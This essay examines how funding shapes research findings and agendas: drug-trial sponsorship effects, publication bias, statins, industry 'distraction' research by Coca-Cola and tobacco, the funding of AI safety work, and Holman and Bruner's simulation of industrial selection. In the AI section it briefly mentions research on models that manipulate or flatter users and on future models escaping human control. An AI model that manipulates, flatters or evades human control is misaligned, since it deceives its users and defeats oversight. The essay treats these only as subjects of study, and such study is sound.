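Efficacy here means the drug's lead over placebo, or over the least effective drug if there was no placebo, measured on a common scale for antidepressants and antipsychotics. The average lead was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average lead. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to beat the others by a statistically significant margin (the average was 24 per cent) and 28 points more likely to come first in its trial (the average was 39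 per cent). These figures come from the February 2024 draft. The abstract of the version published later that year in the *Journal of Political Economy* says that a drug looks "substantially more effective" when its own manufacturer sponsors the trial, but gives no number.

Luck could also explain the difference. A drug may win approval after doing unusually well in early trials, which its manufacturer mostly runs, and later trials by others then find its true, smaller effect. Oostrom checked this by leaving out trials from before approval, and the estimate fell only to 0.145. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave larger trials more weight, so sponsorship seems to have a weaker effect in those trials.

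The pattern across funders supports the idea that the sponsor's interest is responsible. When Oostrom compared industry trials with trials that had no sponsored drug, the effect was 0.16 on an average lead of 0.41. Among pairs where every trial had industry money, it was 0.25 on an average of 0.30. We would expect this if each company's trials lean towards its own product. In trials of Effexor and Prozac, Wyeth's would lean towards Effexor, which it makes, and Eli Lilly's towards Prozac, while a university's would lean neither way. Comparing Wyeth's trials with Lilly's would therefore include two biases, and comparing them with a university's would include only one.

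### How much of the difference comes from missing trials

If the same two drugs do better or worse depending on who pays, either the trials themselves differ or the company publishes a favourable selection. Oostrom first compared the trials. Within a pair of drugs, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients, but they did not differ detectably in size, length, dose, drop-out rate or how ill the patients were at the start. She then used all these characteristics to predict how well each drug would do. The predictions alone produced a sponsorship effect of 0.006 standard deviations, or 4 per cent of the actual effect.

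That estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from −38 to 45 per cent, so the design features she could measure might still account for almost half of the effect. Her data did not include other features, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients or how willing the patients were to keep taking their pills.

The evidence on publication is more direct. Oostrom had results from 77 trials that no journal had published. An extra standard deviation of efficacy was associated with a 15 percentage point higher chance of publication for a sponsored drug, and 3 points for an unsponsored drug, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding the 77 trials to the analysis, counting each once, reduced the sponsorship effect by 20 per cent. ScienceBlog's account of the published study gives the same figure.

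There must be many more unpublished trials than these. To estimate how many, Oostrom took 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23 per cent of them in her data, or about one in four. She then worked out two further scenarios:

- If each of the 77 unpublished trials stands for four like it, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50 per cent.
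- If each trial in the whole sample, published or not, is one of four that somebody ran, the effect falls by about 90 per cent.

The claim that publication bias explains most of the effect is based on the last scenario. To fill the gap, Oostrom had to count each of the 77 trials nineteen times, which is right only if the trials nobody has seen resemble those that eventually came to light through regulators, registries or company websites. She calls the calculation a back-of-the-envelope exercise. It seems safe to say that missing trials explain a substantial part of the effect, but the estimate of nine-tenths is much less certain.

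Selective publication distorts a small benefit the most. Suppose a drug beats placebo by 2 points on average, but chance makes the lead vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 5 points. The company runs many trials and publishes only those in which its drug beats placebo, about two-thirds of them. If the variation follows a bell curve, the average lead in the published trials is 4.8 points, more than twice the true average.

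Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish a trial unless the researchers *preregistered* it, that is, made a public, dated record of its questions and methods before enrolling patients. If missing trials explain the sponsorship effect, it should have shrunk after this change, and Oostrom estimates that it fell from 0.22 standard deviations up to 2005 to about 0.07 later. Among preregistered trials alone, it was roughly zero.

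Registration may not be the only reason the sponsorship effect is smaller in registered trials. A 2007 United States law began requiring companies to report results, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Only 12 per cent of Oostrom's sample was preregistered, so the comparison with unregistered trials is imprecise (the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level). Registered trials also took place about ten years later than unregistered trials of the same two drugs, when companies may have had less to gain from a favourable result. Oostrom finds that the sponsorship effect was larger for drugs that were the first of their kind and for best-selling drugs.

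### Statins and other cases where the difference disappears

For statins, which lower cholesterol, the objection that companies simply test better drugs seems to be right. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* analyzed trials that compared one statin with another, and suggested that financial interests influenced which one did better. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014) later found, in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, that industry trials and other trials reported effects of similar size. The differences in the earlier analysis arose because some statins at some doses lower cholesterol more than others.

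Naci and colleagues used a *network meta-analysis*, which combines direct comparisons between drugs with indirect ones. If statin A lowers cholesterol by 30 per cent more than placebo does, and statin B by 40 per cent more, then B should beat A by about 10 points in a direct trial. If B's manufacturer pays for that trial and B wins by 20, the direct and indirect results disagree, and the network is inconsistent. Naci and colleagues detected no inconsistency. The method would be worse at detecting a bias that raised every drug's results by the same amount, but their comparison of industry with non-industry trials gives some protection against that.

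One possible reason the sponsor matters for antidepressants but not for statins is how the outcome is measured. A laboratory measures cholesterol in a blood sample, whereas a psychiatrist scores depression by watching and talking to a patient. Oostrom notes that a subjective scale leaves more leeway than a laboratory test. The size of the drug's effect may matter even more. In the example above, selective publication more than doubled a true lead of 2 points because chance often erased that lead in individual trials. With the same variation and a true lead of 30 points, almost every trial would be favourable, so the company would have few or no unfavourable results to withhold.

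If this explanation is right, sponsorship should matter again when statin researchers study a question that leaves more room for judgment, and there is some evidence that it does. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed economic studies, which assess whether a drug's health benefits are worth its price. The results depend on assumptions about prices, how long patients keep taking the drug and how much a given fall in cholesterol reduces heart attacks. All the company-sponsored studies concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value. Their estimates of a statin's cost relative to the health it adds were also more likely than those of other studies to fall under $50,000, a common limit for what is worth paying.

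In animal studies, the difference has gone the other way. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 experiments on whether statins prevent clogged arteries, and found a larger benefit in the studies without industry money. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants to know if its drug works, because it loses money if it deceives itself. An academic hoping to publish may have more reason to want a striking result. Still, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though with so few studies that gap could be due to chance.

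Other reports of no difference are weaker than they appear. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* compared effect sizes in cardiovascular trials with and without industry involvement and found almost no difference (a ratio of 1.01). But industry had funded 88 per cent of the trials, and according to the paper, the remaining 12 per cent were too few to rule out a real association.

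*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* covers trials from 2013 to 2015 and breaks them down by field. For each group of trials it gives the odds of a good outcome with the treatment under test, relative to the odds in the control group:

| Field | Trials with for-profit funding | Trials with non-profit funding |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.89 | 1.13 |
| Neurology | 2.12 | 1.13 |
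| Infectious disease | 1.96 | 1.33 |
| Diabetes | 1.86 | 1.12 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 1.83 | 1.56 |
| Autoimmune disease | 4.34 | 2.39 |

The study counts the last three fields as ones where the two kinds of funding did not differ, but the for-profit figure is higher in all three. The gap for diabetes is about as wide as for cancer, but the diabetes estimates are much less precise (the for-profit figure could be anywhere from 1.00 to 3.45). The study also found no difference by funder in trials of devices and procedures, which fits poorly with Cochrane's finding that sponsorship mattered as much for conclusions about devices as for those about drugs. Cochrane had only four papers on devices, so it is still unclear whether sponsorship matters there. Because these trials tested different treatments, a higher figure for industry could again mean that companies had picked better ones.

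Oostrom also finds a null result for antipsychotics alone. Her estimate is 0.09 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from either zero or the 0.22 she finds for antidepressants. The null result for cholesterol is the most convincing of all these because Naci and colleagues could also explain what had produced the earlier difference.

### Nutrition and AI research

There is less evidence outside medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, report that a 2007 analysis of nutrition research by Lesser and colleagues found that studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. The wording suggests an odds ratio. If seven were a ratio of probabilities, at most one in seven of the studies without industry funding could have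 been favourable. Like most of the medical comparisons, this one compares conclusions across many different questions, so part of the gap could come from which questions were studied.

Bosten and Kleinberg study natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They examined 58,687 papers from the field's main publication venues and found that 28 per cent had at least one author who worked for a company. The share had passed a third by 2024. They count any paper with such an author as having a conflict of interest, but add that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. Medical journals routinely ask authors to declare such interests. The association that runs the conferences in their sample did not require this, and Bosten and Kleinberg propose adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

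Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured company funding more directly, using the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers between 2018 and 2022. That is a lower bound, since it misses unacknowledged support, and it leaves out researchers whose only tie to a company is a salary. Among industry-funded papers, 12 per cent were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

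Citations measure how much attention a paper gets. A company with the best computers and the best-known researchers would collect more citations even if funding had no influence on its results. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention an earlier study, which found that 59 per cent of papers in top journals on the ethics and social effects of AI had an author with financial ties to a large technology company. Its subject is close to AI safety, but it does not compare what the papers found either.

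No study appears to have compared the results of AI safety research by funder, so it is unknown whether sponsorship affects findings in this field, or by how much. Bosten and Kleinberg have made their dataset public and suggest using it to test whether papers with industry authors present their findings differently. That would be a useful start, but it would have the same weakness as the early drug studies, because company and university papers would be answering different questions.

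A comparison like Oostrom's would need the same safety test run on the same model under different funders. For example, a developer and a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models or checks safety claims) might each measure how often the model helps with a dangerous request. They would have to use the same version of the model, the same wording for the requests and the same scoring rule, or they would be testing different things. Researchers would also need to know which tests the developer had run but never reported. Oostrom could estimate the effect of missing trials only because she had results from 77 of them and a registry that listed others.

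## How funders choose the questions

Funders influence the choice of questions mostly through routine administration. An agency or foundation that wants research on a subject publishes a call for proposals listing the topics it will pay for. Scientists who need money write proposals on those topics, and a panel picks the best. Even a fair panel can choose only from the proposals it receives. A call also influences the teams it doesn't fund. If a hundred teams compete for ten grants, the ninety that lose have also spent weeks thinking about the funder's topic instead of their own.

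Hiring has a longer effect than a grant. A laboratory that employs an expert on exercise will get exercise studies for years without asking for them, and the expert's students will probably learn to study exercise too.

Neglected questions are harder to notice because a study that never started produces no paper. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the same company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Most of these trials could not show whether a rival company's drug works better, which doctors would like to know.

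### What studies of research agendas have found

In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues published a review of 36 studies of corporate influence on research agendas, which the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises. Nineteen of the studies found that industry tends to favour research on things a company can sell. Food companies, for example, prefer to study single nutrients rather than whole diets because they can advertise manufactured products that contain the nutrient.

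Seven more studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. Companies in these industries set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, and spread those agendas through conferences and committees. In the last ten studies, researchers described their own experience. Industry money tended to move them towards applied work with a commercial use. They disagreed about whether industry should help set research agendas, and those who accepted its money were more likely to approve.

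The internal documents are the best evidence that companies mean to influence agendas, but they come from industries with unusually bad records. Counts of topics cover more ordinary companies but can't show why the topics differ. The interviews are limited because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out, researchers may not notice what has influenced them. The paper adds that studies of direct ties between companies and universities can miss influence on researchers who have no such ties. The studies it cites disagree about whether industry has skewed academic agendas at all, perhaps partly for these reasons.

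It can also be hard to find out who paid. Serôdio and colleagues compared 331 articles that acknowledged Coca-Cola money with the company's published lists of researchers it had funded. For 152 of the articles, no author was on the lists.

Readers cannot always rely on what a funder says about its role. In 2012 Coca-Cola said, in talking points circulated to researchers it sponsored, that it had no part in choosing the topics they presented at an international congress on physical activity. But *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* analyses five email exchanges from 2012 to 2014 in which a Coca-Cola executive discussed which topics those researchers should present.

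### How true answers can mislead

A study of projects sponsored by food companies found that 40 per cent dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent with highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail to analyse, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Still, they are what one would expect if a soft-drink company wanted to draw attention to exercise.

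A company can fund or publicise research, often accurate and of high quality, that draws attention away from its own part in a harm. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) call this technique "industrial distraction" in their paper *Industrial Distraction*. They argue that it can mislead even a perfectly rational reader, and use a small model to show how.

Suppose a reader is 60 per cent confident that sugary drinks cause obesity and 40 per cent confident that inactivity does. If both are causes, there is a 90 per cent chance that obesity will rise in a population that drinks a lot of soda and moves little. If only one is a cause, the chance is 80 per cent, and if neither is, 10 per cent. The reader then learns that obesity has risen, which increases her confidence that sugary drinks are a cause to 77 per cent. Next, a sound study shows that inactivity is definitely a cause. Her confidence about sugar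 becomes:

P(sugar | rise, inactivity) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

Her confidence has fallen by 14 percentage points, although nobody has published anything about sugar. Inactivity can explain most of the rise, so the rise is now weaker evidence against soda.

O'Connor and Freeborn argue that learning something true about inactivity does not necessarily leave a reader better informed, because the company picks the distracting cause and supplies too much information about it, while the reader hears too little about the company's product. Independent research on sugar could restore her confidence, but someone has to fund it.

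The fall in confidence also depends on how the causes combine. In the example, either is almost enough by itself to produce the rise. If two causes instead multiply each other's effects, proof of one gives no reason to doubt the other.

Smoking and asbestos seem closer to this second case. In Galison and Proctor's *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, the historian Robert Proctor gives rough figures in which asbestos or smoking alone might raise the risk of lung cancer fivefold, and the two together might raise it fiftyfold. On these figures, workers exposed to both would have had 90 per cent fewer lung cancers if they had never smoked, because their risk would have been five times the normal level instead of fifty. The reduction would have been the same if they had smoked but never breathed asbestos.

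An asbestos company could therefore truthfully say that nine in ten of these cancers would not have happened without cigarettes, and a tobacco company could truthfully say the same about asbestos. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because most of the cancers required both exposures. According to Proctor, each industry blamed the other, and both built up research to use in court. A jury that heard only one company's research could easily conclude that only the other product was to blame.

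Tobacco companies spent far more on distraction than Coca-Cola is known to have spent. Proctor says that between 1954 and the 1990s, the industry put $450 million through its Council for Tobacco Research, which supported more than 7,000 papers. Most were on subjects such as virology, genetics and immunology that posed no threat to cigarettes. The scientists it funded went on to win at least ten Nobel prizes, and the Council generally let them publish whatever they liked. Nobody could have detected the Council's purpose by reading a single paper. Proctor relies on the industry's secret documents, which describe the Council as a "front" and a "shield".

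Much of this research was plainly worth doing, whatever the industry's motive. The same may be true of research on diet. O'Connor and Freeborn cite historians who found that the sugar industry had paid mainstream scientists to do good work on dietary fat and heart disease, and saw little sign that the money had changed the findings. Meanwhile, egg and dairy groups were funding research on sugar and heart disease. When industries have opposing interests, their combined research may cover the subject fairly well. But this requires each harmful product to have a rival industry that gains from exposing the harm and can afford the research.

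Food companies and researchers they fund reject comparisons with tobacco. They argue, as Barlow and colleagues report, that people who take corporate money do not necessarily advance corporate interests. This may be true of every scientist involved, but a company that pays for exercise research doesn't need the scientists to share or even know its aims.

### Ten honest questions

The choice of questions can matter a lot, even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose an energy drink has ten possible effects, five of them benefits (better alertness, endurance, mood, memory and reaction time) and five of them harms (worse sleep, tooth decay, high blood pressure, anxiety and weight gain). Three of the benefits and three of the harms are real. Each real benefit adds one point and each real harm subtracts two, so the drink's true score is 3 − 6 = −3.

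Suppose a drink manufacturer pays good laboratories to study five possible benefits of its drink and lets them publish whatever they find. The laboratories correctly report that three of the benefits are real and two are not. Nobody studies the drink's harms. Someone who adds up the published findings gets a score of +3, with no harms subtracted, and may trust this score more because two of the company's own studies found no benefit.

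Repeating the studies wouldn't help, because all five would get the same answers. A more careful reader would notice that no one had looked for harms. If she gave each of the five possible harms an even chance of being real, she would expect 2.5 of them, which would subtract five points. Her estimate of the total would then be 3 − 5 = −2, which is close to the truth. Selective funding mainly misleads people who assume that a harm nobody has studied doesn't exist.

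Funding does not change what is found on any of the ten questions. But most customers want to know whether the drink is good for them overall, and the published research leads to the wrong answer to that question.

Technology companies can also influence which causes of harm get attention. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that these companies have shifted research away from how their products work and towards how people use them. Meta, then called Facebook, produced a study arguing that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" to stop users from sharing bad content. Such studies may be correct, but they can't show what would happen if a company changed its algorithm.

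### Who pays for AI safety research

AI developers' own salaried staff do much of the research on AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety work is increasingly moving from universities to companies and non-profits. Companies can pay more. The average doctoral student in computer science gets about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Researchers also believe that they must work at a company to study the most advanced models, although some employees say they have little more access than academics.

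A company that controls what its staff publish can influence which questions they study without forbidding any, since researchers may be reluctant to spend a year on a paper that may never come out. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is one anonymous account of one company.

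Philanthropies pay for much of the work at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Transformer says that United States federal agencies have had little interest in research on *alignment*, making AI systems act according to human values. Most organisations in the field therefore turn to donors who worry about the risks of very powerful AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest.

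Governments also fund research, sometimes together with the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million and said the money would not change how it selected projects.

If OpenAI's statement about its gift is true, the company gave up more control than companies usually have over research they pay for. It can't reject an applicant whose earlier work it disliked, or pull out of a project because the results look bad. The gift could still influence which questions get studied, because OpenAI chose to give to a fund for alignment and not, for example, to one for research on how chatbots affect lonely people. That choice may be a good one, since alignment research could help everyone and not only the developer. Coca-Cola's emails show that outsiders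 might need internal records to check a statement like this, but they are no reason to think OpenAI's is false.

### What each payer would like to find

The maker of a drug wants trials to show that the drug works and is safe, so readers know which direction of bias to suspect, even if they don't know how large the bias is. It is harder to say what an AI developer would like to find.

A developer has reason to want evidence that its models are safe, because customers, regulators and courts may ask for it. But critics also accuse developers of profiting from talk of danger, which Transformer calls "safety-washing". Company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then say that they should build it because they are responsible, and must do so before somebody worse does. These warnings also make the technology sound powerful enough to be worth investing in.

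The charge has some force, but concern about dangerous AI is older than the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about runaway AI in 2003, when neither was selling a chatbot. Evidence of danger can also reduce a developer's sales and lead to regulation. Transformer itself describes communications staff who worry about research that might alarm the public, which suggests that alarm is not always good for business.

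Both accounts can be right, because they concern different claims. A developer may gain from the claim that AI in general will soon be powerful and dangerous, but lose from the claim that the model it sells today is harming its customers. It may also welcome evidence that a rival's model is unsafe, or that a danger exists and its own researchers know how to reduce it. Readers therefore have to consider the developer's interest in each claim separately. A company's report that its current model manipulates users goes against its interest, so it deserves some extra credit. It is harder to tell whether a report that some future model might escape human control serves the company's interest.

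Philanthropic donors who give because they fear a catastrophe may prefer researchers who find signs of one. If the risk turned out to be tiny, many grants would be hard to justify and many people who depend on them would need other work. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) mentions scholars who say that AI safety's links to effective altruism have made people in the field think too much alike. A donor could also favour researchers whose honest methods already tend to find danger.

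Philanthropies can reply that they don't sell anything. A donor who wants to prevent catastrophes has a good reason to find out whether there is anything to prevent, because otherwise the money is wasted. Effective altruists could also support other causes. Transformer notes that the movement began largely with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and Coefficient Giving still funds work on global health. These are good reasons for a donor to welcome bad news about its AI grants, but AI researchers who receive those grants have less reason to deliver it, because a donor who moved the money to malaria would not need them.

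Governments also have mixed interests. Ministers may want the jobs and investment that AI companies promise, and so not want to hear that the products need strict regulation. A security agency may be quicker to fund research on terrorists and hostile states than on ordinary products that work badly. Governments answer to voters, and one department's enthusiasm for AI may meet resistance from another, but this only helps if someone in government is willing to pay for research on the unwelcome question.

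### Which topics developers study

If funding matters, the safety research that AI developers publish ought to differ from what universities publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of 9,439 papers, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. These made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

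The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight subjects they considered risky once a model is in use. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with any of them. The table divides the researchers' counts by each group's number of generative AI papers, after splitting credit for joint papers.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
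|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Commercial interest would explain why companies write about accuracy twice as often as universities do. Customers notice made-up facts or broken code in a model's output, so research on accuracy improves the product. Commercial interest might also explain why companies write less about misinformation, whose victims are often not their customers.

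Developers and universities gave similar attention to the subjects on which companies have most to lose, where the gaps should be widest if developers avoided dangerous questions and universities pursued them. Both almost ignored copyright, although Strauss and colleagues count nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against developers. They wrote about influence on behaviour at about the same rate. Neither published anything on the relationships that people form with chatbots or on addiction, although a finding that a chatbot was addictive would embarrass its maker. There were only six company papers on behaviour and two on copyright, so a few more could change the comparison.

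Universities take industry money too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which the large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding or awards from them. If company money makes academics avoid the same subjects as company researchers, a comparison between the two groups will understate the money's effect.

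Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but also a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes over present harms. They did not test either explanation. Researchers with that outlook might study alignment wherever they worked and whoever paid them. (The authors' own project concerns AI disclosure, three foundations support it, and they conclude that companies should disclose more. This doesn't affect their counts, but it might have influenced which subjects they looked for.)

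Some subjects are also harder to study. Casper and colleagues give the example of social bias in language models. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a group and train it to stop, but the same model may still link groups with different ideas in ways that are much harder to detect. We should expect more research on the insults than on these associations, even with no companies involved.

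Training and method also affect which questions get asked. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 per cent of them in universities, and interviewed 17 to learn why so few people in the field do research with human subjects, the natural way to find out whether a chatbot manipulates its users. Researchers with a technical background tended to value such studies less. But the most common obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants, so funding may explain part of this neglect. A funder can keep a question off the agenda without wanting to suppress it, by paying for computing time but not for a year of interviews.

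The neglect may also have eased since March 2025, when Strauss and colleagues' data end. Bo and colleagues describe a recent increase in human studies, including large experiments on emotional reliance and on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users.

A stronger test of whether funding explains the pattern would follow the same researchers as their funding changed. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. If people who studied persuasion at a university dropped the subject after joining a developer, while similar colleagues who stayed kept studying it, that would be much better evidence of an agenda effect than a difference in averages. It would not be conclusive, because some may have moved in order to work on something else.

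## How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

A funder can change a field's answer to a question without changing any researcher's mind, by finding scientists whose methods already tend to give the answer it likes and paying them to do more of the same. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this *industrial selection*. Their main example is the heart drugs that won approval because trials counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths. The conference that settled on this measure only partly explains the approvals, because the companies had also been choosing which cardiologists to pay.

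### Whom the drug companies paid

Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed that suppressing extra heartbeats might prevent sudden death, was cautious about his own idea. In 1979 he warned that the drugs then in use could worsen irregular heartbeats and threaten patients' survival. He also thought the vast majority of people with extra heartbeats needed no treatment. The cardiologists around him at Harvard sorted patients by risk, treated only those in most danger, and judged a drug by whether the patients lived.

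Joel Morganroth, who later led the conference, and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. Both were building their reputations on trials that counted extra beats. The number of extra beats is a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and trials that used it took days or weeks instead of years. Other researchers tested whether a drug could block an attack they had set off electrically, and the drugs tended to look less effective in their trials than in those that counted beats.

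The method that suited the companies best was therefore also quick and cheap, and they went to people like Morganroth and Winkle for their research. Morganroth doesn't seem to have changed his views for the money. Holman and Bruner point out that the methods he recommended in 1986, when he had industry funding, were the ones he had used in 1978. Winkle began to study the drugs much more rigorously after he noticed that they might have deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

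Researchers whose views stayed favourable kept their funding and published a great deal. They later wrote textbooks, organised symposia and sat on panels that advised the Food and Drug Administration. Counting beats gradually became the normal method, even among cardiologists with no industry money.

Winkle's case is the best evidence that the companies selected researchers, because his funding changed only after his views did. But a cancelled contract is also a warning to everyone who hears about it. If a colleague of Winkle's had played down side effects to avoid losing a contract too, that would have been corruption, but from outside it would have looked just like selection. Holman and Bruner accept that the researchers had conflicts of interest, but argue that these were not the main cause of the disaster.

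The government-funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) exposed the drugs' harm. In *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), an article from NIH, the United States government's medical research agency, Mike Lauer recalls that many doctors thought it unethical to give some patients a placebo in such a trial because it seemed so obvious that the drugs worked.

The design of CAST made the failure of the surrogate especially clear. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 heart attack survivors, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. By the surrogate measure, treatment had already succeeded in every patient in the comparison. Yet patients on two of the drugs died about two and a half times as often as those on placebo. Greene, Roden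 and colleagues (1992), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the trial of the third drug also ended early, after too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it.

Many industry-funded cardiologists helped lead CAST, which suggests that they honestly wanted to know the answer. Their involvement also means the field corrected itself, though only after doctors had written hundreds of thousands of prescriptions.

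Besides selection, unpublished results also delayed the discovery. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in which nine of the 49 patients on the drug died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators attributed this to chance. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993, when the investigators said that earlier publication might have given warning of the trouble ahead. Without those results, cardiologists could still have missed the danger even if their funding had been perfectly balanced.

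### Five laboratories

A hypothetical example shows how selection can reverse a conclusion. Five laboratories each test a drug on 100 patients. Their methods vary in strictness, and they report success rates of 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55 per cent. Together they report 225 successes in 500 patients, or 45 per cent. Everyone agrees that 50 per cent of patients recover without treatment, so the drug appears to do more harm than good.

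The manufacturer then pays for another 700 patients at each of the two laboratories with the highest rates. Each gets the same rate as before, which adds 350 successes at one and 385 at the other. The total is now 960 successes in 1,900 patients, or about 50.5 per cent, so the drug looks slightly better than no treatment, even though every laboratory has kept the same method and accurately reported the result for every patient.

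The manufacturer could have raised the pooled rate to 50 per cent for less money by paying only the most favourable laboratory. This would have taken 500 extra patients, rather than the 1,000 needed when the money is split between the top two.

A reader can undo the effect by averaging the results of the five laboratories instead of the 1,900 patients, which gives 45 per cent again. But this will work less well over time if laboratories that do more research also train more researchers. The two funded laboratories used to do 40 per cent of the research and now do 84 per cent. If they also train 84 per cent of new researchers, and the newcomers copy their teachers' methods, the newcomers' results will average 50.5 per cent. Once the newcomers have their own laboratories, averaging by laboratory will give the wrong answer too.

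This bias can arise only when the laboratories get different results. If all five had measured 45 per cent, the pooled rate would have stayed at 45 per cent no matter how many extra patients the manufacturer paid for, or at which laboratory.

### Holman and Bruner's simulation

Holman and Bruner built the same elements into a computer simulation adapted from one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In it, 20 researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. The researchers don't know these rates and have to find out which option is better.

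In each round, every researcher tries whichever option they currently think is better, running between 50 and 100 tests. They share their results with connected colleagues, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. They have no interest in money, and funding has no direct influence on what they believe. These simulated researchers can't shade their results without realising it, so the model shows that real researchers need not have done so for funding to bias their field.

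The researchers do differ in method. The computer gives each researcher their own success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true rate. One researcher's method might show the drug working 41 per cent of the time, and another's 52 per cent. The variance of the curve, σ², measures how diverse the methods are.

There is also turnover. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer's beliefs are random, but he or she copies the method of someone already in the field. If E is the number of tests a researcher runs per round, the chance of copying researcher k is

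P(copy k) = E(k) / total E of all the remaining researchers

Someone who runs twice as many tests is therefore twice as likely to pass on a method. Industry comes in through a simple rule. It funds researcher i if

i's success rate for the drug > 0.45 + T

and each funded researcher can run F extra tests per round. In the main runs T was 0.03, so a researcher qualified if his or her method showed the drug working more than 48 per cent of the time. F was either 20, which is about a quarter more than the average researcher's own output, or 100, which more than doubles it.

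Even before Holman and Bruner added a funder to their model, moderate diversity of method (σ²) led the whole field to use the drug by mistake in many runs. Industry money made this mistake more likely, and more money made it more likely still. When σ² was zero, industry money made no difference, because everyone's method gave the true 45 per cent and the company funded only researchers whose methods gave at least 48.

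They then added a public agency that gives grants to productive researchers. This made the field less reliable, even though the agency's money was independent of the company, because the agency gave it mainly to people the company had already picked. In the simulation, the agency supported anyone who ran more than 75 tests a round, and an industry grant added 20 tests. Researchers' own output ranged evenly from 50 to 100 tests, so about half would qualify without help. With an industry grant, anyone whose own output was above 55 would qualify, which is nine in ten.

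When the agency ignored tests that industry had paid for, its grants made the field considerably more reliable. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) proposes a similar rule, under which universities would stop counting industry-supported funding as a sign of good performance.

The simulated agency is cruder than most real ones because it defines merit as the number of tests. A panel that read the proposals might notice that a productive cardiologist was counting the wrong thing. But panels also look at publication records, and Holman and Bruner note that many of the industry-funded heart researchers also had National Institutes of Health grants.

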